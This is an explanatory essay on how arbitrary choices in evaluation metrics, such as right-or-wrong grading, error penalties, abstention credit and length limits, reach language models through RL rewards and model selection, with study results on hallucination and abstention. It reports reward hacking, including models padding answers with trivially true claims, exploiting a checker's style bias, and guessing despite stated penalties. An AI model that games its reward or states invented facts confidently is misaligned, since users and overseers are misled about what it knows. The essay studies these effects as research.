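# How arbitrary evaluation design choices become trained-in model behavior

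## What an evaluation metric is and how it reaches a model

An evaluation metric is a rule that turns a model's outputs on a set of tasks into a number. Developers of large language models use these numbers to compare models, track progress during training and, increasingly, train the models themselves. A metric usually comes as part of a benchmark. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks and described each as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon, the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. In GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning and the task is to give short answers to word problems. The metric is exact match, under which an answer scores 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Of the benchmarks reviewed, 81.3% used exact match at least in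 part, and 40.7% used only exact match.

Someone who wants to measure mathematical reasoning has to decide whether a nearly right answer earns any credit, how long the model may write, how many attempts it gets and how to average the results. The nature of mathematical reasoning settles few of these decisions. They would be minor details if developers only reported the scores, but developers also use the scores to train and choose models, so these decisions can shape a model's habits.

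### A model that is 30% sure

Suppose a model has a candidate answer with a 30% chance of being right. It can give the answer or abstain, for example by writing "I don't know".

Suppose a model's guess has a 30% chance of being right. Plain accuracy gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so guessing scores 0.3 on average, abstaining scores 0, and the model should guess. Another rule, often called net score, gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Guessing then scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so the model should abstain. Both rules are defensible. Accuracy measures how many questions the model can get right, and net score also penalizes wrong answers.

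A fuller statement of purpose may not settle whether a model should guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that OpenAI's own guidance ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, without attaching numbers. Error penalties of 1 and 0.25 both fit that ranking. The 30% guess is not worth making at a penalty of 1, but at 0.25 it is worth 0.3 − 0.175 = 0.125, so the model should answer. The correctness threshold, the confidence above which a model should guess, therefore depends on a number that the guidance doesn't specify.

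Real models differ in how often they abstain. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost everything and gets more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains, but o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy.

### Three routes from metric to behavior

A score affects a model only if developers act on it. They can use the metric as the training reward, use it to select data, methods or checkpoints (saved intermediate versions of a model), or use it to decide which finished model to release.

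A metric reaches a model most directly as a reward in reinforcement learning, where the model produces outputs, receives a number for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kind that scored higher. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) describes how researchers in translation and summarization used metrics that count the words an output shares with a reference text as rewards. Some of the resulting models wrote broken sentences that scored well. Gehrmann also argues that evaluation metrics and reward models, the learned scorers that supply training signals, do the same job under different names, in research communities that rarely cite each other.

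For tasks with checkable answers, the evaluation metric and the training reward are now nearly the same. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an openly documented training recipe, introduced the term reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training that replaces the learned scorer with an automatic check of correctness. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses a reward of 1 if the model's answer is equivalent to the reference and 0 otherwise, which is how a mathematics benchmark is graded. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) lists rewards with other cutoffs, including unit tests for code and overlap thresholds for models that outline objects in images.

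Most RLVR systems, according to the same survey, use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It works by comparison. The model writes several answers to one question, the grader gives each a reward, and the method computes an advantage for each answer:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training then adjusts the model to lower a quantity called the loss. Lowering GRPO's loss makes the words of answers with positive advantage more likely and the words of answers with negative advantage less likely. If all the answers to a question earn the same reward, each has zero advantage, so their rewards don't change the model.

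Take a group of eight answers to a hard question, of which two are right, five are wrong and one is "I don't know".

| Answer | Reward under accuracy | Advantage | Reward under net score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (2) | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.60 |
| "I don't know" (1) | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | +0.44 |
| Wrong (5) | 0 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.73 |

The eight answers are the same in both cases, but training on accuracy makes "I don't know" less likely next time, just as it does a wrong answer, while training on net score makes "I don't know" more likely. Design choices can also come after scoring. *OR Else* (2026) treats the advantage and the loss as separate choices, and notes earlier work on a bias in GRPO that can favor longer responses, even though a right-or-wrong grade doesn't depend on length.

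A metric can also affect a model through selection. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers in effect optimize scores throughout development, when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. Their experiment shows how such a choice can depend on the scoring rule. They tested a simple technique for reducing made-up answers, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. With Google's Gemini 3 Pro on SimpleQA, the technique lowered accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61 but raised net score from 0.43 to 0.52. A team would therefore drop the technique if it selected on accuracy but keep it if it selected on net score. Accuracy also fell and net score rose with the three other models they tested, from OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic.

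Choices made using a benchmark can affect models far beyond it. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt recalls that researchers often searched for promising designs on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images in ten classes, before scaling them up. Metrics can also influence models through training data. Gehrmann notes that developers commonly use metrics to generate the training data for reward models and pay little attention to which metrics they use.

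At the last step, a company can use a metric to choose which variant of a model to release to the public. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) audited Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by letting visitors vote between two anonymous answers, and found that Meta had 27 private variants on it just before it launched its Llama 4 models. Google had 10. If a company releases the variant that scores best, the released model will have whatever habits won it votes, even though the test didn't change any of the variants. The audit did not identify which habits separated the winners from the rest.

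The routes probably differ a lot in strength. A reward acts on every answer the model samples in training and can make a behavior that was rare at the start more common. Selection can only choose among existing variants, and a single choice among 27 carries less than five bits of information about the metric. Developers select many times while developing a model, which partly offsets this limit.

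### What makes a choice arbitrary

A design choice in a metric is arbitrary if the metric's stated purpose does not determine it, so that a different choice would have been equally defensible. The term does not imply carelessness, and it does not cover plain mistakes. Kalai and colleagues contrast the minor harm of inventing an acronym's expansion with the greater harm of inventing an elevator's capacity limit. A test of elevator-safety advice that does not penalize errors fails its purpose, so that choice is a mistake rather than an arbitrary one. The size of the penalty, above some minimum, may still be arbitrary.

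Limits on length are a harder case, because computing costs money and a limit can look forced. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) gave its mathematics models a budget of 3,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) because the base models could handle only about 4,000 in total. Some limit was therefore unavoidable, but 3,200 would have been as easy to defend. It would also have been as easy to defend marking an answer that hits the limit wrong, leaving it out of the average or giving credit for the part that exists. Limited resources can thus justify having a limit, while its value and the scoring of unfinished answers remain arbitrary. Sometimes the evaluation's purpose determines these too. If the aim is to measure what a model can finish on a phone within a set number of tokens, that number is the limit, and an unfinished answer that is useless to the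 phone's owner should earn nothing.

Right-or-wrong grading, which gives wrong answers no penalty, can be exactly right for some purposes. Consider a search for a mathematical proof in which a computer checks every attempt. A wrong attempt takes only a moment to check and a right one ends the search, so the searcher wants the model to guess even when its chance of being right is 30%, or 3%. Kalai and colleagues also accept that a reliable model guesses when its instructions say that errors carry no penalty. The same score becomes a problem when somebody uses it for another purpose, such as ranking assistants for people who will act on an answer without checking it. Whether a metric is arbitrary therefore depends on what it is used for, and that can change without anyone editing the benchmark's code.

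### Absorption, and four questions for any claimed case

Absorption is a lasting change in a model's behavior that follows a design choice in the metric developers used to train or select the model. Absorption is easy to claim, because for almost any unwanted behavior one can find a metric that would reward it. Four questions help to assess such claims.

1. Does the choice change the best policy? A policy is a model's rule for choosing outputs, and this question needs only arithmetic. Kalai and colleagues proved that when a grader gives only 1 or 0, and gives 0 to abstentions, abstaining is never optimal, whatever the model believes about the answer. Other choices drop out at this stage. Paying 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for errors looks gentler than paying 0 and −1, but the second scale is the first one stretched and shifted. Every strategy keeps its rank, and GRPO computes identical advantages.

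2. Does the model move that way? Training can stop early, or settle on something else that scores as well. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes how two agents can reach the same exact-match accuracy when one searches for evidence and the other guesses from memory. The score can't tell them apart, so an experimenter has to measure the behavior itself.

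3. Does changing only that choice change the behavior? This takes at least two training runs that share everything else. *Why2Speak* (2026) has the right design. Two runs began from the same checkpoint with the same settings, one rewarded only for correct decisions about whether to intervene, the other with an added bonus for decisions that depend on the model's written reasoning. The measure of dependence stood at 0.126 before training, at 0.046 after training on correctness alone and at 0.080 after training with the bonus. Anyone who saw only the bonus run, before and after, would conclude that the bonus had weakened the dependence. Next to its twin, it seems to have preserved some. (The paper calls the change modest, so the case is better as a lesson in method than as a finding about rewards.)

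4. Does the behavior persist where the metric is absent? A model that guesses because the prompt promises no penalty is following instructions. It has absorbed something only if it also guesses in ordinary conversation, with no mention of scoring, or on kinds of task that the training left out.

The proof and the SimpleQA experiment in Kalai and colleagues' paper establish that the incentive exists and can change a selection decision. They trained no models, so their results don't show how much the incentive changes a model's behavior or whether the habit lasts. For a company's released model, an outsider can work out which policy scores best and test the model for the habit, but can't rerun the company's training with one rule changed. Controlled evidence therefore has to come mostly from open models or from the companies.

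### What absorption is not

Contamination means that a model's training data included the test questions or close variants of them. Bean and colleagues cite results in which models do markedly worse on newly written questions similar to those in GSM8K, and contamination is the likely reason. New questions under the same scoring rule expose contamination, but they would not remove a habit of guessing, because that habit depends on the rule rather than the questions. The distinction between contamination and the effects of scoring is less clear for a slow kind of contamination that Bean and colleagues also describe, in which a field keeps the methods that happen to suit a popular benchmark. This is contamination in the usual sense if the methods suit the benchmark's questions, but absorption through selection if they suit its way of scoring.

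Training can reinforce guessing even when a model doesn't exploit the grader. If a model guesses somebody's birthday and happens to be right, the grader correctly accepts the answer, and training reinforces the guessing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, therefore seems too narrow when it says that RLVR can fail only when a model finds solutions that pass the check without being correct, for instance by exploiting weak test cases in a coding task. Fixing weak tests would not stop training from rewarding lucky guesses.

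Goodhart's law, as Gehrmann states it, is that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. The broken sentences that scored well on word overlap are a fair example, and the problem there was the whole approach of counting shared words. Absorption is a more specific case of the law. Anyone claiming it has to name one feature of the metric and an alternative that would have served the purpose equally well, and then predict how the model would have behaved under the alternative.

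Finally, the choice of metric can change how a model appears to perform even when the model itself is unchanged. The best-known dispute about this concerned "emergent abilities", which *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) defined as abilities absent from smaller models and present in larger ones. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the sudden jumps in performance came from the scoring. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and exact match requires five right tokens in a row, the score is roughly p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the expected number of wrong tokens falls steadily from 2.5 to 0.5, while the exact-match score rises sharply from 0.03 to 0.59. When they rescored the same GPT-3 outputs on arithmetic problems by counting token errors, the jump became a gradual improvement.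 More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under two metrics, exact match and right-or-wrong multiple choice.

The metric may not explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored intermediate checkpoints on two multiple-choice benchmarks with smooth metrics and still found that performance rose sharply only after the error in predicting text fell below a certain level. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested. The rescoring experiment involves no absorption, because the outputs were the same under both metrics, but absorption could begin once somebody acts on the curve. If a team abandons a line of small models because exact match stays near zero, even though token errors are falling steadily, it has selected on the artifact,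 and its choice of metric now affects which models it builds.

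## Right-or-wrong grading and the incentive to guess

Right-or-wrong grading gives credit only for correct answers, so "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer, even though a wrong answer is worse for most people who ask a question. Whether guessing raises a model's expected score depends on how much a metric penalizes wrong answers relative to "I don't know."

### The confidence above which answering pays

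Suppose a metric gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for an error, where L is zero or more. If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, giving it scores on average

p − L(1 − p)

and abstaining scores 0. Answering pays when the first quantity is above zero, which rearranges to

p > L/(1 + L) = t

The number t is the correctness threshold. For a model that is 30% sure:

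| Penalty L | Threshold t | Average score of the 30% guess | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | Answer |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 | Abstain |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.3 − 2.1 = −1.8 | Abstain |

When wrong answers carry no penalty (L = 0), a guess can never score less than an abstention, and it scores more on average if it has any chance of being right. On a multiple-choice question with four options, random guessing scores 0.25 on average. A penalty of 1/3 for a wrong answer would reduce that average to zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the preprint of their later *Nature* paper, that some human exams have such penalties, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT.

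Partial credit for abstaining does the same job as a penalty. If a metric gives c for a right answer, a for an abstention and e for an error, the threshold is

t = (a − e)/(c − e)

If a right answer scores 1, abstaining 0 and an error −3, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 0.75. Scores of 1, 0.75 and 0 give the same threshold, because it depends only on where the score for abstaining falls between the scores for an error and a right answer. Plain accuracy scores abstaining the same as an error, so its threshold is 0.

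The incentive to guess can be very weak. A model with no idea of somebody's birthday gains about 0.003 points on average by naming a date. If it writes eight random dates in GRPO training, there is about a 2% chance that any of them is right. Otherwise every reward is zero, and the question has no effect on the model. If each answer instead has a 30% chance of being right, at least one of eight is right 94% of the time. Training should therefore encourage guessing mostly through questions the model sometimes gets right, and a habit of inventing birthdays would have to generalize from those.

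### From benchmark scores to guessing

Kalai and colleagues use this incentive to explain why language models still hallucinate, meaning that they confidently state plausible falsehoods, after years of work on the problem. They start from a proof that abstaining is never the best response to a right-or-wrong grader. The grader must accept some answer other than an abstention, so at least one such answer has a chance of scoring. The proof doesn't apply to questions whose official answer is "unknown", which a few benchmarks include.

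They then argue that most influential benchmarks grade this way. They examined ten, taken from four leaderboards as these stood in June 2025:

| How the benchmark scores a response | Benchmarks | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice accuracy | GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | None |
| Multiple choice or exact match | BIG-Bench Hard | None |
| Equivalence to a reference answer | Omni-MATH, MATH (level 5) | None |
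| Multiple choice or equivalence | Humanity's Last Exam | None |
| Automatic check that the response follows instructions | IFEval | None |
| Code change passes unit tests | SWE-bench | None |
| Language model rates the response from 1 to 10 | WildBench | Partial |

Even WildBench may favor guessing. Its grading instructions assign a score of 3 or 4 to a response that doesn't help the user, which probably describes "I don't know", and 5 or 6 to a fair response that may contain made-up facts. Ten benchmarks is a small sample, and one of the leaderboards, HELM, belongs to a much larger collection in which some tests accept abstentions. Still, Google and OpenAI both published their models' results on GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and OpenAI also did so for IFEval and MATH. Developers were therefore tracking at least these five benchmarks, none of which gives credit for abstaining.

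There is less evidence for the next step, that scores steer development. Publishing a score shows that a company cares about it, but not how often a team rejected a more careful model because it was less accurate. The researchers' test of a consistency check on four models shows that choosing by accuracy can lead to the wrong choice, but they weren't making that choice for a real product.

The preprint concludes from this that models learn to guess. It compares two hypothetical models with the same knowledge, one that admits uncertainty and one that always guesses. The guesser scores higher on nearly every leaderboard, so developers who follow leaderboards will end up with models that guess. This holds only if no opposing pressure is stronger, such as companies' training for honesty or users' complaints about invented facts.

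The preprint gives a good reason to doubt that a few dedicated hallucination tests would be enough to discourage guessing, because a model that abstains loses points on almost all other benchmarks. By contrast, one test can stop a model from beginning too many responses with "Certainly", since dropping the word doesn't lower its scores elsewhere.

The full SimpleQA figures for GPT-5-mini and o4-mini show the size of the problem:

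| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

A penalty of 0.09 per error would be enough to put GPT-5-mini ahead of o4-mini, and at a penalty of 1, GPT-5-mini scores −4.8 and o4-mini −56.2. GPT-5-mini also seems no less able to answer the questions. When Kalai and colleagues told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%.

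The comparison also counts somewhat against the argument it illustrates. GPT-5-mini abstains on most of these questions even though OpenAI publishes accuracy scores, so the company was able to resist whatever pressure the leaderboards exerted. The proof and the survey are solid, but the claim that scoring made models guess remains an inference until somebody changes the scoring and trains a model.

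### Errors that pretraining would produce anyway

Kalai and colleagues also prove that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection, tends to produce errors even if every document in the collection is true.

The proof uses a text generator to classify statements, counting a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. If the model rarely generated errors, this test would be good at telling true statements from false ones. Where the test does badly, the model must therefore generate errors, at a rate of roughly twice the test's error rate or more. Birthdays are a clear example, because a person's name doesn't predict the date. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

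A pretrained model would invent birthdays even if there were no benchmarks, so an invented fact in a released model is not by itself a sign of absorption. The theorem also doesn't show that the errors are permanent. It applies to models whose probabilities roughly match the training text, and later training can change those probabilities, in the extreme case until the model answers "I don't know" to everything. The argument about scoring is meant to explain why developers haven't trained their models to say "I don't know" more often.

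### Training runs that differ in the penalty

*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) introduces Reinforced Hesitation, which is ordinary RLVR with the scoring changed to 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for an error. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on 80,000 logic puzzles about an island where some people always lie and the rest always tell the truth. They used penalties of 0, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 in separate runs. In every run, the researchers prompted the model to write "I don't know" if it wasn't confident.

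With no penalty, the model answered almost everything despite that instruction, and got about 15% wrong. With a penalty of 1, 2 or 5, wrong answers fell below 2%, and the model abstained on 60–95% of the hard puzzles but only around 5–10% of the easy ones.

Larger penalties had less predictable effects. At a penalty of 10, the model temporarily abstained on 97% of easy puzzles before it recovered. At 20, it ended up abstaining on everything, even though the best policy is still to answer whenever the chance of being right exceeds 95%, and many easy puzzles should have met that threshold. The model probably made many errors early in training, lost 20 points for each, and so quickly stopped answering. Once it abstains on every attempt at a puzzle, all the attempts earn the same reward, so training has no better attempt to reinforce.

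The comparison is close to ideal, but two other things differed between the runs. The run without a penalty used slightly different training settings. The researchers also deducted half the error penalty for badly formatted responses, including any longer than 4,096 tokens, so raising the error penalty also raised the penalty for exceeding that limit. Before training, about 90% of the model's attempts at hard puzzles hit the limit, so some of the abstentions may have begun as a way to avoid being cut off.

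A second set of runs used a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, and difficult problems from the MATH benchmark. All the runs started from the same checkpoint, which had already learned the answer format. Mohamadi and colleagues tested each trained model on 2,538 problems, with 16 attempts at each:

| Penalty | Threshold | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
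| 1 | 0.50 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

Raising the penalty from 0 to 1 nearly halved the errors and reduced correct answers by less than one percentage point. Raising it from 1 to 2 hardly changed the errors. When the researchers graded all five models with a penalty of 2, the one trained with a penalty of 1 scored slightly higher than the one trained with a penalty of 2. For this model and these problems, having a penalty mattered far more than its exact size until the penalty became large, so having no principled reason for picking a particular value between 1 and 5 is less of a concern.

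These runs are good evidence that a model learns the behavior its scoring rule rewards, but weaker evidence about whether that behavior lasts outside the test. Models trained on one set of medical questions showed the same pattern on another set, but the prompts still offered abstention as an option, and the experiment did not test the models in ordinary conversation.

The researchers also tested 11 released models for a guessing habit, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They stated the penalty in the prompt, up to 100 points per error, and asked for answers that would maximize the score. On 1,273 medical exam questions, no model ever abstained, although they got between 6% and 36% wrong. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, some models responded to the penalty, and GPT-4o's abstentions rose from 5% to 21%. In one mathematics problem with a penalty of 5, DeepSeek-V3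 called the question ambiguous, wrote that "I don't know" was the safest response, and then gave a wrong number.

Guessing against stated instructions is stronger evidence of a habit than guessing when the prompt doesn't mention errors, but it doesn't identify the cause. The companies trained these models in many different ways, and several of the 11 are ordinary chat models rather than models trained mainly for reasoning.

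### Reasoning training and unanswerable questions

If right-or-wrong rewards encourage guessing, models trained more on them should abstain less. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets, which together contain more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer outright. Some have a false premise, some have no known answer, and others lack a necessary detail, such as the dog's weight in a question about how much medicine to give it.

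*AbstentionBench* (2025) compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, even in mathematics and science. Letting them reason for longer generally improved their accuracy on answerable questions but made their abstention worse. Their written reasoning often expressed doubt that their final answers left out. Similarly, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't.

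The 24% figure rests on only two pairs of models, as Ravikumar (2026) notes in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, a position paper on abstention. Both reasoning models, DeepSeek's R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, learned to reason by imitating reasoning that other models had written, not through right-or-wrong rewards. They may have inherited the habit of guessing from a model trained with such rewards, but the comparison can't separate that from the effect of learning to write long chains of reasoning.

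Tulu 3 allows a more direct comparison because its developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the final stage, RLVR, made the model less likely to abstain when it should. This would be expected if the grading rewarded guessing. But RLVR used tasks with checkable answers, so the model may also have abstained less because it practiced only on questions that had an answer. The checkpoints don't show which explanation is right, so they don't show whether training needed a penalty for errors or some unanswerable questions.

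Some evidence suggests that the effect spreads to other tasks. Ravikumar describes an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which reinforcement learning on GSM8K's school mathematics problems made a model more likely to call software tools that didn't exist, though the training involved no tools. But tool errors also rose when the researchers prompted a model to reason without any new training, so reasoning itself seems to contribute, whatever the reward.

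### A binary reward with a different cutoff

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) found in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* that an all-or-nothing reward can discourage guessing more than a graded one. Their binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR) is 1 if a checking model finds no contradiction between a response and a set of retrieved web documents, and 0 otherwise. They compared it with VeriScore, a graded reward equal to the share of a response's claims that the documents support.

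The results for Qwen3-8B, before and after training with each reward, were:

| | Wrong answers, PopQA | Wrong answers, GPQA | False claims in long responses | Response quality, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.2% | 50.0% | 61.9% | 54.7 |
| Graded reward (VeriScore) | 43.6% | 41.1% | 40.6% | 42.2 |
| Binary RAR | 26.8% | 28.3% | 37.5% | 53.9 |

PopQA is a set of short factual questions, and AlpacaEval uses a language model to compare responses with those of a reference model. Both rewards made Qwen more truthful, but the graded one made its responses noticeably worse. Under the graded reward, the model learned to write general statements that were trivially true. A response with eight true claims and two false ones scores 0.8 under that reward, and adding ten obvious truths raises the score to 0.9 without correcting either error. Binary RAR gives both versions a score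 of 0.

Binary RAR differs from accuracy in how it treats abstention. "I don't know" contradicts no document, so it earns 1, the same as a right answer. With c = 1, a = 1 and e = 0, the threshold formula gives t = 1. Accuracy is also a binary reward, but its threshold is 0.

A threshold of 1 means that a model could get the full reward by never answering. A second term in the training objective, the KL penalty, discourages this by penalizing the model for moving its output probabilities away from their starting values. The best compromise between the reward and the penalty raises the probability of every error-free response by the same factor. The method should therefore remove errors without changing the relative probabilities of those responses, as the 2026 conference version of *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* reports.

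Suppose the original model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, answers wrongly 60% and abstains 10%. The reward doesn't set the ratio of right answers to abstentions, so that ratio carries over from the original model. If training removes all the errors, right answers rise to 75% and abstentions to 25%. On a question where the original model is right 1% of the time and abstains 9%, the new one would abstain 90% of the time.

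The trained model behaved much like this. It abstained on 55% of PopQA questions, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from 22% to 40%. When Chen and colleagues required it to guess, it did as well as it had before training, so it hadn't lost the knowledge.

Where the cutoff is set also matters. The researchers tried making VeriScore binary by giving a reward of 1 to any response that scored at least 0.5, but response quality still suffered. Nearly half the claims in a response can then be unsupported without lowering its reward, and a model can still add safe claims to reach the cutoff. Binary RAR withholds the reward if there is even one contradiction, so extra claims only add risk. If each claim has a 95% chance of passing, a response with ten claims earns the reward 60% of the time, and one with thirty claims only 21%.

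That also pushes the model toward short responses. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6. Nearly all the lost claims were false, since the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. But when the researchers weakened the KL penalty in a separate test, the model began to give brief, uninformative responses.

The experiments don't fully isolate each choice. The thresholded VeriScore differs from Binary RAR in how it checks claims as well as in its cutoff. Another variant used the same checking model but had it give a rating from 0 to 10, and the trained model exploited the checker's bias toward certain styles. So coarse grading probably has some value when the grader is unreliable. The most useful missing run is Binary RAR with abstention worth 0. The threshold formula predicts that this change would bring back much of the guessing, even though the reward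 would still be binary.

Unlike accuracy grading, binary RAR accepts any claim that the retrieved documents do not contradict, so a false statement about an obscure subject may pass because no page mentions it.

### After a prominent index began to deduct for errors

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, introduced a benchmark in November 2025 that deducts for errors. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The index is

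100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

with partly right answers and abstentions counting as 0. The error penalty is therefore 1 and the threshold is 0.5. The launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), gave the familiar reason: grading without a penalty encourages both models and the companies training them to attempt every question.

At launch, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, and a model that refused every question would have come fourth. The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model didn't get right. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had one of the two highest accuracies, 39%, and a hallucination rate of 81%.

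Scores have since risen a great deal. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first with 54 on the results page for the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which launched in October 2026. Scores rose even though removing questions that had become too easy lowered most models' scores. The public release of some questions doesn't seem to explain the rise, because models do about equally well on the public and private ones.

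A higher index can mean more knowledge or less guessing, and the published figures allow a rough separation:

| Model | Version | Index | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Original | 4.8 | 36% | 31% | 48% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 54 | 59% | 5% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 46 | 68% | 22% | 69% |

The shares of wrong answers, Carbon's accuracy and Fable's hallucination rate are calculated from the other published figures. If Claude 4.1 Opus had kept its accuracy but guessed as rarely as Carbon, it would have scored about 29. If it had kept its rate of guessing but had Carbon's accuracy, it would have scored about 38. Less guessing accounts for between a third and a half of the 49-point difference, ignoring the change in questions.

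Google's models changed most. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro's hallucination rate was more than three times Claude 4.5 Haiku's 26%. Gemini 3 Pro then took the lead with 13 points, mainly because it was more accurate, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. In the current results, Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%.

Anthropic's results moved in the opposite direction. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the benchmark, but it gives wrong answers to roughly two thirds of the questions it doesn't get right, a higher share than Claude 4.1 Opus did a year earlier. One would not expect this increase if the penalty had changed habits across the industry.

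Even Google's improvement can't confidently be attributed to the AA-Omniscience index. There is no comparison model that was developed without the benchmark in existence, and GPT-5-mini was already abstaining on most SimpleQA questions before the benchmark was created. The benchmark's prompt also tells models to answer only if they are confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. A model that got better at following instructions would therefore improve on the benchmark, but might guess as much as ever when a user asks a question without those instructions. A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge either. According to Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in mid-2026, at 1%.

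It is also unclear which number companies would try to raise. The firm's headline Intelligence Index, which combines nine benchmarks, no longer uses the net score. According to the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, AA-Omniscience contributes 10% of version 5.0 through accuracy and 5% through the non-hallucination rate. If the index simply adds these, a model like Carbon should guess only when it is more than about 58% sure. A model like Fable 5.1 would, probably unintentionally on the designers' part, gain almost nothing by turning an abstention into a right answer, because its existing errors would then make up a larger share of the questions it didn't get right.

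A sharper test would measure how confident models must be before they answer. If developers had trained or selected models on the net score, that threshold should be about 50%, and there is no reason to expect general training for honesty to produce that particular number. Measuring the threshold would require each model's confidence in each answer, along with prompts that don't mention errors. Artificial Analysis' published scores include neither.

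## Length caps, time limits and truncated lists

Truncation means cutting off an output, an episode or a list at a fixed limit, or ignoring whatever comes after that limit. A task can also end naturally, as when a robot falls over or a model finishes its answer. The difference matters for scoring because a robot that has fallen will get no more reward, while one that was still walking when time ran out would have kept getting it.

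Gymnasium, a widely used software library for reinforcement learning, distinguishes termination, where the task reaches a natural end, from truncation, where a time limit stops it. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, give the example of a car that has to complete a set number of laps. If the race ends after the last lap, the car should drive as fast as it can, even if it would crash just past the finish line. If only the simulation stops there, the car should drive as though it had to keep racing, which is slower but safer. OpenAI Gym, the library that Gymnasium replaced, didn't clearly separate the two cases.

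### Time limits for game and robot agents

Researchers who train agents to play games or control simulated robots usually stop each attempt, called an episode, after a fixed number of steps. Frequent restarts expose the agent to more varied situations. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) showed that a common way of handling these stops makes agents behave as if nothing after the limit mattered.

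Many agents learn by estimating the value of each state, which is the total reward they can expect from then on. A discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for every step it stays upright, and γ is 0.99. If it can stay upright forever, every state is worth

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100

Training improves these estimates by moving each one toward a target, which is normally the reward for the current step plus γ times the estimated value of the next state. When the robot falls, it has no future rewards, so the target is only the current reward. The common mistake is to use only the current reward at the time limit too. The last state before the limit then gets a target of 1, although its true value is 100.

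The corrected update is

target = reward, if the task itself has ended

target = reward + γ × estimated value of the next state, otherwise, including at a time limit

In the example, the corrected target is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100.

Without the correction, the error is worst near the limit. A robot with 300 steps left would still get a value of about 95, but one with 50 steps left would get about 40. An agent whose input doesn't include the time left can't tell these situations apart, so it learns an average of conflicting targets.

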